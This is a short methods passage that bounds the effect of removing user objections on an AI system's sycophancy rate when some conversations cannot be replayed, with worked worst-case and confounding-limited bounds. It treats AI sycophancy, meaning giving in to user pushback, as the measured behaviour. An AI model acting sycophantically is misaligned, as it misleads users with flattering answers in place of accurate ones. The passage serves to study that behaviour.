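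An analyst who can replay only some of the conversations can use bounds for the rest. Suppose that removing the objections lowers sycophancy from 18% to 14% in the 90% of pushback conversations that are suitable for replay. In the other 10%, the log shows the same 18% rate, but the rate without objections could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The average effect is then between

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 82 = −4.6 points

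and

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 18 = 5.4 points.

Even a small share of conversations that the analyst can't replay can leave the sign of the average effect uncertain. In this example, about 4.7% is enough. But the worst case is extreme, and assuming a limit on confounding in those conversations makes the bounds much tighter. With a lambda of 2 for those conversations alone, their rate without objections would be between 4.5% and 18%, and the average effect would be between 3.6 and about 5 points.
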